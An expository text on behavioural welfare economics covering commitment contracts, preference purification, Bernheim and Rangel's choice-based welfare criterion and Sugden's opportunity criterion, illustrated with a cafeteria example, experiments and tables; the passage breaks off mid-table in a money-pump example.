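A contract that makes people exercise or save more may still leave them worse off. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered low-income people a savings account with regular instalments and let them choose the savings plan and the penalty for falling behind. Bank savings rose substantially on average, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money.

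John suggests that many people chose penalties too small to make them keep to the plan. In the earlier example of Tuesday's task, a deposit worth 3 was enough to make the woman do it. If she had put down only 1, she would have skipped the task and lost the deposit, leaving her worse off than if she had made no commitment. In John's data, the people who seemed to understand their present bias best were less likely to sign up and less likely to default, and they chose larger penalties. The people harmed by weak contracts may be those who are only partly aware of their bias.

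Of the people who took up contracts to go to the gym more, 35 per cent missed their targets and lost $80, or about $28 per person who signed up, on average. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the extra exercise made up for only part of such losses, leaving people who accepted the 12-visit contract $18.69 worse off on average. People also tended to put off their visits and crowd them into the last days, when going was sometimes not worth the effort.

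These estimates use a person's long-run preferences as the standard, so they give no extra weight to the present. The researchers acknowledge that this is contested. Someone who stays at home on a wet Thursday may think she has chosen well, and by her standard that day, the pressure to go is a further burden.

The result also depends on who receives the forfeited money. If the gym or an employer returns it to everyone, the contracts produce a small gain overall, because the penalties only move money between people, who still exercise more. But the researchers estimate that paying every member $1.90 per visit would increase attendance by the same amount and do more good, because it would spread the extra visits across more people and more days.

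Another possible standard is what people do when the restriction ends. Clients left the money in 109 of the 110 locked savings accounts that reached their chosen date within the year. This suggests they didn't resent the arrangement, but many of the accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos (about $2), which was hardly worth a trip to the bank.

### How exceptional is the wish?

Between 10% and 30% of the people in the Philippine experiments accepted restrictions on their own money. That isn't rare, but the participants were smokers and bank clients, not a cross-section of the public. Mistakes and social pressure probably inflate such figures, while ignorance of one's own present bias may reduce them, so neither Sugden nor Schubert can infer from take-up rates alone whether people want to be bound. Penalties and locked accounts are also fairly harsh, and people may be more willing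 to accept milder commitments, such as the appointments that Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025) consider in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*.

The value gym members placed on a reward for each visit is more direct evidence of what they wanted. On average, they would have paid between $1.78 and $3.00 for each extra visit they expected the reward to cause. This supports part of Schubert's view, because it suggests that people quite often want to act differently from how they expect to act. But such a reward takes no options away, and someone who would welcome it may still refuse a penalty.

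The evidence mostly supports Sugden's claim about restrictions when people have to pay for them. Laibson names Schilbach's study of drinkers as one exception to the rule that people won't pay much to be bound. Sugden already makes an exception for harmful and addictive products, including alcohol. But when Giné and colleagues offered smokers a commitment contract, about nine in ten turned it down.

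## Can true preferences be recovered from mistaken choices?

A smoker who turns down a commitment contract may be making a mistake, and so may a gym member who accepts one. If choices are this unreliable, a decision-maker who gives people what they choose may not be giving them what they want. Many economists respond by still judging welfare by preference satisfaction, but using a person's latent preferences, which are those she would supposedly reveal if she made no errors of information, attention, reasoning or self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to reconstruct these preferences "preference purification".

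Harsanyi drew a similar distinction in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). A person's manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought policy should satisfy her true preferences. This standard works well for the man who ordered red wine without knowing that it gave him migraines, but it is harder to apply when a person isn't missing any fact.

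### The cafeteria

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made purification influential in public policy. In their best-known example, the director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever she displays most prominently. She has to put the food in some order. Sunstein and Thaler call it incoherent to try to give customers what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on the order. They conclude that she should pick the order that makes customers best off. They call this libertarian paternalism because she steers customers for their own good without removing any options.

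In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein add that the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The cafeteria director can't put the fruit in front just because she thinks people should eat more of it. She has to work out what each customer would judge best. Thaler and Sunstein come closest to a method when they remark that people often make bad decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The director would have to ask what a customer would take under those conditions.

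If this works, the director can claim that she is only helping customers to carry out their own wishes. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate, by contrast, overrides a genuine wish, because the child wants the chocolate and isn't mistaken about enjoying it.

### The rational agent inside the shell

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that there may be no latent preference for the director to find. Suppose a customer called Joe takes whichever is in front, cake or fruit. His latent preference can guide the director only if it is the same under both arrangements. Otherwise it would depend on the order she is trying to choose. Sunstein and Thaler assume that latent preferences don't depend on context, but they never defend the assumption.

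The director could avoid the problem by measuring Joe's welfare with something outside his mind, such as his health, because fruit is equally nutritious at either end of the counter. But then he would be better off as judged by a dietician rather than by Joe himself. If Joe is to be the judge, his own reasoning has to make his judgement coherent. Defenders of purification must therefore assume that people could reason their way to coherent preferences, and that only errors stop them.

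Infante and colleagues find no support for this in psychology. Psychologists can explain both Joe's choice of cake and his choice of fruit by the fact that a prominent item attracts more of his attention. Neither explanation involves a coherent preference that the display has distorted. Slow, reflective thinking, which some economists treat as the rational part of a person, evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and on top of it, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of coherent preferences by itself.

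According to Infante and colleagues, anyone who purifies preferences implicitly pictures a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent knows what it wants, but the shell gives it poor information, muddles its calculations and carries out its decisions badly. Welfare economists then try to work out what the inner agent wants.

Infante and colleagues test this picture by imagining SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not settle which is better for him overall, because he may have no precise view of how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth. If they don't, he will still feel drawn to whichever food is in front, as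 Joe does, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would violate by taking it. In that case, neither display order reveals Joe's true wish, because even a perfect reasoner with his tastes would choose according to the display.

A defender could insist that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to rank cake and fruit, if necessary by picking one arbitrarily. But the director cannot discover which he would pick, and an imaginary person's arbitrary choice would be little evidence of what Joe prefers.

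The argument is compatible with some people having latent preferences. If Joe would firmly prefer fruit after thinking it over, and takes cake only because he didn't notice the fruit, the director can help him by moving the fruit to where he will see it. But Infante and colleagues have shown that Joe's inconsistent choices alone are not evidence that this is true of him.

### Correcting a patient's gambles

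Economists have also developed formal methods of purification. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker (2001) consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. She once answered a survey about risky treatments, but her answers were inconsistent with expected utility theory. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker propose estimating how far her answers departed from the theory, removing those departures, and choosing the treatment that ranks highest under her corrected preferences.

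Infante and colleagues test the method on a well-known pair of choices, the Allais paradox:

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

Many people take the safer gamble in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. If we set the utility of winning nothing at zero, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of $500,000 is greater than 0.10 times the utility of $2.5 million. The second implies that it is less, so no set of utilities can fit both choices.

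The usual explanation is that the step from 99 to 100 per cent feels larger than the step from 10 to 11 per cent. The method treats this as an error about probabilities. But people facing these choices have just read the probabilities, and if asked how likely a 1 per cent outcome was, they would presumably say 1 per cent. Their choices are consistent with false beliefs about the probabilities but don't show that they hold any.

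Leonard Savage, who helped develop expected utility theory, made both of these choices himself when he first saw the problem. After restating the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, he decided his second choice had been a mistake and changed it. Someone else could restore consistency by changing the first choice instead, so the doctor can't infer from Savage's example what her patient would have decided.

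Infante and colleagues accept a more modest use of the method, which they call regularisation. Because the doctor has to choose something, she may remove inconsistencies from the patient's answers so that she can apply a theory she trusts. They object only if she claims to have uncovered what the patient really wanted.

### Errors that people would admit

Sunstein has replied to Sugden that many errors are obvious and harmful, whatever philosophers conclude about latent preferences. Infante and colleagues agree about some of them. In some energy markets, competing companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. It is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less. But this case is easy because an observer can rank the tariffs by price without knowing what the customer thinks, and there is no similar way to rank cake and fruit.

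In *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018), Sunstein separates cases in which people have clear preferences beforehand, or a self-control problem they want to overcome, from cases in which they would be content with more than one outcome. He accepts that the "as judged by themselves" standard does not identify a single best nudge in the second kind of case. This concedes much of what Infante and colleagues say about Joe, but policymakers can still use the standard in many other cases.

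One natural condition for counting an error as obvious enough is that the person would acknowledge it once someone pointed it out. Fuel-economy rules, which require manufacturers to make the cars they sell more efficient on average, are a good test case. American regulators have counted the money drivers save on fuel among the main benefits of these rules. But a driver who wanted those savings could usually have bought a more efficient car without any rule, so the regulators need some reason to think her choice was a mistake.

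People sometimes have a true preference that their choice doesn't reflect. Suppose two cars are identical except that one costs $1,000 more and saves $200 of fuel a year for ten years. A buyer who chose the cheaper car because she never worked out the fuel costs would probably admit to a mistake. Larrick and Soll (2008), in *The MPG Illusion*, found that people also tend to judge fuel savings by the difference in miles per gallon, which is misleading. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a car that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 500 gallons. Going from 25 to 50 saves only 200, although the difference in miles per gallon is larger. Few people would still think the second change saves more fuel after seeing the arithmetic.

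Other buyers know the fuel costs and want the faster or roomier car anyway. One can test how common they are by giving buyers the figures and seeing whether they choose differently. Allcott and Knittel (2019), in *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, did this at car dealerships and online, and found no significant effect on the average fuel economy of the cars people later bought. Some buyers may have ignored the information, so this doesn't prove that buyers had chosen well. But it makes it harder for a regulator to claim that the rule gives most buyers what they would choose if they knew the costs. She could still defend the rule because it reduces pollution that harms other people, whether or not buyers are mistaken.

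The timing of the acknowledgement matters too. A driver who has to buy a smaller car may grow fond of it and later say the rule did her a favour, just as Aneri would be glad of whichever job she took. Such approval is weak evidence that the earlier choice was a mistake, because the policy helped to produce it. It is better to ask buyers before the purchase, when they have the figures but haven't yet adapted to either car.

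### Reasoning from what a person already wants

Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) offers a way to make sense of latent preferences without assuming an inner agent. She starts from a dilemma. If latent preferences are mental states that people already have, then every inconsistent choice goes against the chooser's own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what people would want in ideal circumstances, it is unclear why they should count as those people's own preferences. For example, someone who knew everything in every library might have no wish to read, but that is no reason to think an ignorant person has no interest in books.

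Thoma's solution starts from the person's present desires about features of the options, such as how healthy, tasty or cheap they are. Her latent preferences are the ones she would reach by reasoning perfectly from those desires, without changing the basic ones. A choice can be mistaken by this standard even if she has never ranked the options. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth may choose another dessert over a mince pie because she wrongly thinks the pie contains meat, even though the pie would better satisfy her own desires.

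This gives a clear meaning to "as judged by themselves", but it doesn't justify purification in its full form. Joe likes food to be both healthy and tasty, and his desires may be too vague to settle how much taste he would give up for health. Thoma therefore rejects the assumption that everyone has a complete set of latent preferences. She would correct only clear mistakes and leave options unranked where a person's remaining choices conflict, as Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's method allows. She also questions correcting even clear mistakes. If we defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, it isn't obvious why we should overrule them when they are wrong about how to get what they want.

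Purification can also be defended without assuming an inner agent or a settled wish. Beck (2023), in *The econ within or the econ above?*, grounds purification in structural rationality, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together. On this view, coherence is a standard that applies to Joe whether or not any part of him already meets it.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that rationality may require coherent preferences, but denies that this tells an economist which preferences to ascribe to someone. In her example, a person is choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one close to nature. She prefers the small flat after an annoying journey, and the large one when the estate agent's office is full of pictures of beautiful landscapes. She has a reason to settle on one, since someone who charged her a fee for every change of mind could take her money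 indefinitely. But she could avoid the fees by settling on either flat.

An economist who settles the matter for someone has to rely on something other than that person's own judgement. Thoma observes that writers on nudging tend to presume that people really prefer the healthier food. Thoma also observes that methods like the one for the unconscious patient impose a neutral attitude to risk. Beck thinks that economists can properly use reasons of this kind to settle the matter. These may be good reasons, but they are the economist's, so the economist can no longer claim to defer entirely to the person's own judgement.

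### True preferences that depend on context

A defender of purification could instead accept that Joe's true preferences vary with the display, so he might truly prefer cake when cake is in front and fruit when fruit is. This is plausible where the setting changes the experience. Restaurant decor can make a meal more enjoyable, for instance, and Thoma would count the decor as part of what the diner chooses. Drawing on the economist Michael Bacharach, Infante and colleagues similarly argue that Joe may see his options as "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", and that he contradicts himself only if someone else decides that cake at the front and cake at the back are the same option.

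This defence makes Joe consistent but leaves the director without guidance. Whichever order she uses, he gets what he truly prefers under that order. To choose between the two orders, she would have to know whether he is better off with cake in front of him or with fruit in front of him, and he has never made that choice.

### An impossibility result

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2022) presents these difficulties as an impossibility result. Their argument uses four assumptions, which they state formally in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (2023). Here, x C<sub>γ</sub> y means that a person chooses x over y in context γ, and x ≻<sub>γ</sub> y means that x is better for her than y in that context.

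| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option is better for her only if she would choose it in some context, and it is better if she would choose it in every context | x ≻<sub>γ</sub> y only if x C<sub>γ′</sub> y for some γ′; x ≻<sub>γ</sub> y if x C<sub>γ′</sub> y for every γ′ |
| Choice context-independence | She makes the same choices in every context | C<sub>γ</sub> = C<sub>γ′</sub> for all γ, γ′ |
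| Normative context-independence | The same things are better for her in every context | ≻<sub>γ</sub> = ≻<sub>γ′</sub> for all γ, γ′ |
| Consumer sovereignty | What she chooses in a context is what is better for her there | C<sub>γ</sub> = ≻<sub>γ</sub> for every γ |

If a person's choices never depend on context, the other two assumptions follow from normative individualism. She chooses the same option in every context, so that option is better for her in every context. Standard welfare economists could therefore endorse all four assumptions without deciding which mattered most.

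Joe chooses cake when cake is in front and fruit when fruit is in front. Consumer sovereignty implies that whichever food he chooses is better for him in that context, but normative context-independence implies that the same food is better for him in both. The two assumptions contradict each other, and purification requires normative context-independence. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think this assumption has only limited justification when behaviour varies with context, and conclude that there might be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent ones.

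"Impossibility" is a strong word for a contradiction that arises only for someone who holds both assumptions. A defender of purification has already given up consumer sovereignty by treating some choices as mistakes. The remaining assumptions are consistent, but they don't determine how to rank Joe's options. He sometimes chooses cake and sometimes fruit, so normative individualism permits ranking either one as always better. Ten separate pairs of foods like this could allow up to 1,024 combinations of rankings. The defender therefore needs an independent account of which choices are errors. One is available for the energy tariffs, but nobody has supplied one for the cake. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025), Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose replacing consumer sovereignty with a weaker principle, "consumer autonomy", that allows for errors.

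The defender could also drop an assumption that is not in the table. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev assume, for convenience, that one of any two options is always better for the person. Without that assumption, the director can leave cake and fruit unranked and still conclude that liquorice is worse for Joe than either, if he never takes it, wherever she puts it.

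## Can welfare be judged from inconsistent choices themselves?

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008, published in a journal in 2009) builds a general method on the idea of leaving cake and fruit unranked while placing liquorice below both. Economists can defend their reliance on choices by arguing either that a person's choices reveal her true objectives, or that her choices deserve respect because they are hers, whatever lies behind them. Bernheim and Rangel take the second view, so they don't look for latent preferences and try to judge welfare from whatever a person's choices have in common.

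### Ranking only where choices agree

The economist first decides which choices to learn from. Bernheim and Rangel call these the welfare-relevant domain. Each of them pairs a menu with the context in which the person chooses from it. An option x is then unambiguously better for her than y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y anywhere in the domain when x is available. If C(X, d) stands for whatever she is willing to choose from menu X in context d, the definition is

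x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any (X, d) in the domain where X contains both x and y

Suppose the domain contains two contexts, and in each of them Joe takes whichever available item comes highest in his order for that context.

| Context | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake in front | Cake | Fruit | Liquorice |
| Fruit in front | Fruit | Cake | Liquorice |

Joe never takes liquorice when he could have cake or fruit, so cake and fruit are both unambiguously better for him than liquorice. He takes cake over fruit in one context and fruit over cake in the other, so those two are unranked. Being unranked is different from being equally good. If the cake and fruit were equally good, a slightly bigger slice of cake would be better than the fruit. But Joe may still take the fruit whenever it is in front, in which case the bigger slice and the fruit are also unranked.

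P* can never form a cycle. Suppose cake beat fruit, fruit beat liquorice and liquorice beat cake. Joe could not then take anything from a menu of all three, because he never takes an item when something that beats it is available. He does take something, so at least one of the three comparisons must be false. The proof requires the domain to include the three-item menu, and Bernheim and Rangel assume it includes every finite menu.

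P* also makes as many comparisons as any rule can without overruling a choice in the domain. Ranking cake above fruit, for example, would overrule Joe's choice on the days he takes fruit when cake is available. Because P* never overrules a choice, anything he chooses counts as a best option on its menu, meaning that P* ranks nothing else there above it. An option he never chooses from that menu can also count as best. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. On the large menu, P* ranks nothing above either strawberry or leaving with nothing. An adviser could say that leaving was best because the shopper did so, or that strawberry was best because he chooses it whenever the decision is manageable.

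If every menu can arise in every context, and choices within each context are coherent, P* gives the same results as the multi-self Pareto rule with one self for each context. Like that rule, it often leaves options unranked.

### What is lost as contexts multiply

Adding a context to the domain can remove a ranking but never create one. In the table below, the director starts putting liquorice by the till, where Joe ranks cake first, then liquorice, then fruit. Later, a colleague gets Joe talking about his childhood, and he then ranks liquorice first, then cake, then fruit.

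| Contexts in the domain | Rankings that survive |
|---|---|
| Cake in front, fruit in front | Cake over liquorice, fruit over liquorice |
| The same, plus liquorice by the till | Cake over liquorice |
| The same, plus the talk about childhood | None |

A rare mistake can undo a welfare ranking just as a real change in preference can. Suppose Joe picks up liquorice instead of cake one time in a hundred because he isn't looking. The chance that he never slips in 100 such choices, and so that cake still ranks above liquorice, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. After 500 choices it is below 1 per cent. The longer an economist watches Joe, the less she can conclude about his welfare. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that in a domain of all conceivable situations, inconsistencies "might render choice essentially useless as a normative guide".

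Milder inconsistencies leave fewer welfare comparisons unsettled. Suppose a shopper will pay up to £8 for a bottle of wine after thinking about a low number, and up to £12 after thinking about a high one. Buying it for £6 is then unambiguously better for her than going without, and buying it for £15 is unambiguously worse. Only prices between £8 and £12 are in doubt. Bernheim and Rangel show that as such effects shrink, their criterion approaches the ordinary welfare criterion.

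Following the majority of contexts, instead of requiring them all to agree, can produce a circular ranking. Suppose Joe's rankings in three contexts are cake, fruit, liquorice; fruit, liquorice, cake; and liquorice, cake, fruit. Cake beats fruit in two of the three contexts, fruit beats liquorice in two, and liquorice beats cake in two. Voting can produce the same circle, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out that many of the impossibility theorems about combining different people's preferences also apply to combining one person's choices across contexts.

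### Discarding choices made under a misunderstanding

To rank more options, the economist has to exclude some choices from the domain. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim 2016) gives an example, which Sugden discusses in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. Norma chooses between a yellow box of pears and a red box of apples. Someone has told her what is in them, but she misremembers and takes the yellow box, expecting bananas. If she had looked inside, she would have taken the red one. Bernheim discards her actual choice because she didn't understand what she was choosing. He concludes that the red box is better for her because she would have chosen it after looking.

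Bernheim restricts this pruning to errors of fact or logic and doesn't use it to correct people's judgements about what matters to them. So it doesn't help with the office worker who ordered an apple and a week later wanted chocolate, since she understood both snacks on both days. Bernheim and Rangel discuss such reversals. Some people would discard the later choice because they think temptation distorts it. Others would discard the earlier one because they think a person can't properly appreciate a pleasure in advance. Bernheim and Rangel think that choices alone can't settle this, and they are willing to keep both choices in the domain and accept that the options are unranked.

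### Pricing the same investment twice

Pruning requires evidence of misunderstanding. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021) found a way to collect it for compound interest, which is paid on earlier interest as well as on the original sum. They asked people recruited online to value the same future payment under two descriptions. The simple description might promise $20 in 36 days. The complex one would then promise the proceeds of investing $10 for 36 days at 2 per cent a day, compounded daily, which is 10 × 1.02³⁶, or about $20.40. Participants chose between each promise and various immediate sums, which showed how much money today they considered equally good. Each person valued ten such pairs in random order, and the researchers didn't mention that the promises matched.

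Someone who understands compound interest should value both versions almost equally, however impatient she is. Ambuehl and colleagues put the simple version in the welfare-relevant domain, leave the complex one out, and measure a person's error as

|r<sub>c</sub> − r<sub>s</sub>|

where r<sub>c</sub> is her valuation of the complex version and r<sub>s</sub> her valuation of the simple one. Suppose Norma's valuations are $11 and $15. If a bank offers her the investment for $12, she turns down something worth $15 to her and loses $3. The loss is greatest when the price is just above $11, and then it is almost $4. The gap between her valuations is therefore the most that her misunderstanding can cost her on this investment.

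The researchers used this measure to judge two short courses on compound interest. In a 2014 experiment with 504 people, some watched a video based on a popular investment guide, while a control group watched one about index funds. A 2018 experiment with 401 people added practice questions and individual feedback to the video, and its control group took a similar course on a different financial topic.

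| | Video only: control | Video only: taught | With practice: control | With practice: taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on compound interest | 39% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Average value today of an investment that will pay $1 | 59 cents | 73 cents | 60 cents | 75 cents |

In the published version, Ambuehl and colleagues report that only the course with practice and feedback reduced the average severity of people's errors. The courses look equally good if they are judged by test scores. The same is true if higher valuations count as an improvement, as many researchers would assume because people tend to underestimate compound growth.

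To find out why, the researchers split the 2014 video in two. One version dropped most of the explanation but kept the rhetoric, including a remark attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe. It raised valuations about as much as the full video did, with almost no effect on test scores. The other kept the explanation without the rhetoric, and it raised scores but hardly changed valuations. So the full video seems to have taught people some arithmetic and separately made compound interest more appealing to them, including to some who already overestimated it.

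Different groups took the two courses, four years apart. Ambuehl and colleagues also analysed the combined data and attributed the difference in results to the courses rather than the participants.

Norma may have other biases that affect her answers to both versions, such as giving the future too little weight or doubting that the researchers will pay. Under fairly broad conditions, such biases change the measured loss by roughly the same factor whatever the misunderstanding, so the measure can still show which course helps her more. If she multiplies the value of future money by β because of present bias, and thinks a certain payment will arrive only with probability π, her true loss is about 1/(πβ) times the measured gap. With β at 0.7 and π at 0.8, a gap of $4 means a true loss of about $7. Scaling up the loss treats present bias as a defect, which Bernheim and Rangel had been careful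 not to assume, but comparing the courses doesn't require knowing the factor.

### Two descriptions, or two languages?

Sugden accepts that the two investments are equivalent and that Norma's valuations are inconsistent, but he denies that this makes her valuation of the simple investment correct. Investment firms use both final values and rates of return to describe how a fund has performed. Sugden compares these to two languages, with the principles of compound interest as the rules for translating between them. A person who gives different answers in two languages has contradicted herself, but this doesn't show which answer was right.

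Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) replies that the method only assumes that Norma cares about how much money she pays or receives now and later. Sugden answers that it is just as true that she cares about the rate of return. He also doubts that someone untrained in finance values an investment by working out the payment and then discounting it. If Norma doesn't think in these two steps, she may have no belief about the payment for an economist to correct.

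Bernheim also suggests a way to tell the descriptions apart. When Norma sees only the rate, she may be willing to pay to find out what she will receive, but if she already knows what she will receive, she may be unwilling to pay to learn the rate and the sum invested. If so, the two descriptions don't have the same standing for her. This is a good answer for investments, because Norma can spend $20 but not a rate of return, and she doesn't know what she is being offered until someone does the calculation.

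The same test wouldn't help with the disease problem. Anyone can work out that if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so nobody would pay for the translation. But people's choices still depend on the wording. Sugden's comparison with languages fits that case much better.

Sugden's broader complaint about pruning is that it brings back the inner rational agent. To call Norma's choice a mistake, the economist has to reconstruct how she would have reasoned without the misunderstanding. He does not make this complaint about leaving conflicting choices unranked, and concedes that he was unfair to call that part of the method "rather unhelpful".

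### What each method gives up

Other economists want a ranking with no gaps, which would tell them which of any two options is better. The values that Lecouteux and Mitrouchev identify help to show what they must give up to get it. Normative individualism ties what is better for a person to her own choices. When those choices depend on context, normative context-independence (the same things are better for her in every context) conflicts with consumer sovereignty (whatever she chooses in a context is better for her there). Economists who want a complete ranking then have to give up context-independence, consumer sovereignty or both.

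| Method | Normative individualism | Normative context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P* | Kept | Kept, where it ranks options | Weakened: it never overrules a choice in the domain |
| Preference purification | Intended, but doubtful | Kept | Given up |
| Ranking closest to the choices | Kept | Kept | Given up |
| Experienced utility | Doubtful | Given up | Given up |

Most of these verdicts are Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's, but they describe Bernheim and Rangel as keeping all three values within a restricted set of unambiguous choices. That isn't quite right, because P* lets conflicting choices stay in the domain. Bernheim and Rangel instead give up the assumption that one of any two options must be better.

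The third method in the table treats inconsistency as error around a single ranking. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, among others, have developed versions of it, in which the economist looks for the ranking that best fits a person's choices and counts departures from it as losses of welfare. Suppose Joe eats at the cafeteria on 100 days, and the director puts cake in front on 60 of them and fruit on 40. He takes whatever is in front. The ranking that best fits his choices puts cake above fruit and treats the 40 days he took fruit as mistakes. If she had put fruit in front on 60 days and cake on 40, the method would have ranked fruit above cake, so her past displays would determine the standard she uses to judge the next one.

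Glenn Harrison and Don Ross avoid this by estimating people's attitudes to risk in simple laboratory tasks, then using the estimates to judge decisions such as buying insurance. They acknowledge that the estimates are the economist's own prior beliefs about a client's welfare, and they imagine a client who has hired the economist and agreed to this arrangement. The client's consent removes much of the worry about paternalism, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate.

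Experienced utility measures welfare by the pleasure and pain people feel, not by what they choose. The idea is Jeremy Bentham's, and Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin revived it in 1997. Kahneman proposed recording how good each moment feels and combining the records. This could rank cake and fruit for Joe, but the economist needs a rule for combining the moments, and Joe's choices don't supply one. Suppose a woman rates every day of a week's holiday at 6 and every day of a four-day trip at 9. The totals are 42 and 36, so adding up ranks the week higher, even if she remembers the short trip more fondly and would book it again. Kahneman at first held that policies should increase good experiences even if people don't then describe themselves as happier. He later came to think that what people remember may matter more, but neither view comes from the people whose welfare is being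 judged.

### Where the analyst's own view comes in

Even P* depends on a judgement about what counts as context, since Joe contradicts himself only if cake at the front and cake at the back are the same option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner made the choice instead. A car's colour would stay the same, so it is part of the option. The time at which Joe chose would no longer apply, so it is part of the context. By this test, being hungry when a snack arrives is part of the option, and being hungry when ordering it is context. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other economists may draw the line elsewhere, and claim only that their framework helps to locate such disagreements.

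The line is harder to draw when a person might not object to an influence. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev imagine a voter who supports a politician partly because the politician's team has artificially raised his visibility on social media. An economist may assume that the voter would care about this manipulation if he knew of it, but the voter may consider it an acceptable part of campaigning. The economist can't tell from his vote, but might find out by telling him about the manipulation and letting him reconsider. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would rather make people aware of what influences them than guess what they would otherwise have preferred.

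How much an economist has to assume beyond the choices themselves depends on the comparison. Joe never takes liquorice over cake, so she needs little more than a reasonable list of contexts to say that liquorice is worse for him. To correct Norma's valuation of the investment, the economist also has to assume that Norma cares about the money she will receive, which Norma would almost certainly confirm. But to rank cake against fruit, the economist has to decide how much pleasure is worth how much health, and to rank the apple against the chocolate, she has to choose between a person's earlier and later wishes. She can't answer either question from the choices alone, however sophisticated her analysis. The cafeteria director therefore can't use P* to decide whether to put the cake or the fruit at the front, though she still has to put something there.

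## Can economics serve people without knowing what they prefer?

The cafeteria director can't tell whether cake or fruit is better for Joe, but she doesn't need to know his tastes to see that offering both gives him more to choose from. Sugden builds a form of economics on such comparisons, starting from a hunch that the case for markets doesn't depend on people having coherent preferences.

Under his standard for a single person, the individual opportunity criterion, having more options is in her interest whether or not her preferences are coherent. Her opportunity set is everything she could choose, and one set is better than another if it contains everything in the other plus something else worthwhile. Unlike Kreps's theory, this standard doesn't require a list of possible tastes.

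Sugden compares his advice to a financial adviser's. A 30-year-old choosing a pension plan doesn't know whether at 80 she will want a world cruise, nursing care or a bequest for stray dogs. Her adviser can still tell her that a larger pension is in her interest, without judging what matters in her life. Sugden addresses citizens in the same way, as people deciding what they want from markets and governments. His approach is contractarian because he advises these citizens rather than a planner who weighs everybody's welfare.

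People may value being able to act on a preference even when nothing stable lies behind it. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) played people an annoying noise and asked them to consider hearing it again for a sum made from the first three digits of their social security number. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept, and those with numbers above the median asked for 60 per cent more than the others. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) accepts that there may be no considered preference behind such answers. But he describes buying a chilled sweet drink in a shop on a hot day, although he normally dislikes sweet drinks and might have ignored the can if it had been on a lower shelf. He finds that on reflection he still values having been able to buy the drink, even though his preference for the drink itself may not survive.

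A critic could reply that wanting something is not, on its own, a reason to get it. Sugden answers that a contractarian should ask only whether people value such opportunities, and whether they can do so without contradicting themselves. The second question is difficult when someone uses her opportunities to make herself poorer.

### Trades that add up to a loss

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves a person poorer even though she wants to make each one. Suppose Tom prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear, and a pear to an apple. He starts with an orange and pays 10p to swap it for an apple. He pays another 10p to swap the apple for a pear, and a third 10p to swap the pear for an orange. He now has an orange again but 30p less, and his preferences would lead him to make the same trades again.

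But Cubitt and Sugden (2001) showed in *On money pumps* that a person can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be safe from money pumps. Tom, for instance, might refuse the last swap because he remembers that he started with an orange.

Someone who can't predict his own changes of mind has a harder time protecting himself. In Sugden's main example, Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. The next day, he can sell it back for £9. When Joe is unhappy, he likes risk and prefers the ticket to £11, but when he is happy, he dislikes risk and prefers £9 to the ticket. Each mood is equally likely on any day. If he buys the ticket while unhappy and wakes up happy, he sells it and loses £2, and in either mood he would rather never have bought it.

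Sugden gives never buying a utility of 0 in both moods, and buying then selling −1 in both. Keeping the ticket is worth 2 by Joe's unhappy preferences and −2 by his happy ones. If Joe is unhappy on the first day, his expected utilities are:

| What Joe is free to do | By his unhappy preferences | By his happy preferences | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, and sell the next day | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
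| Buy, but not sell | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

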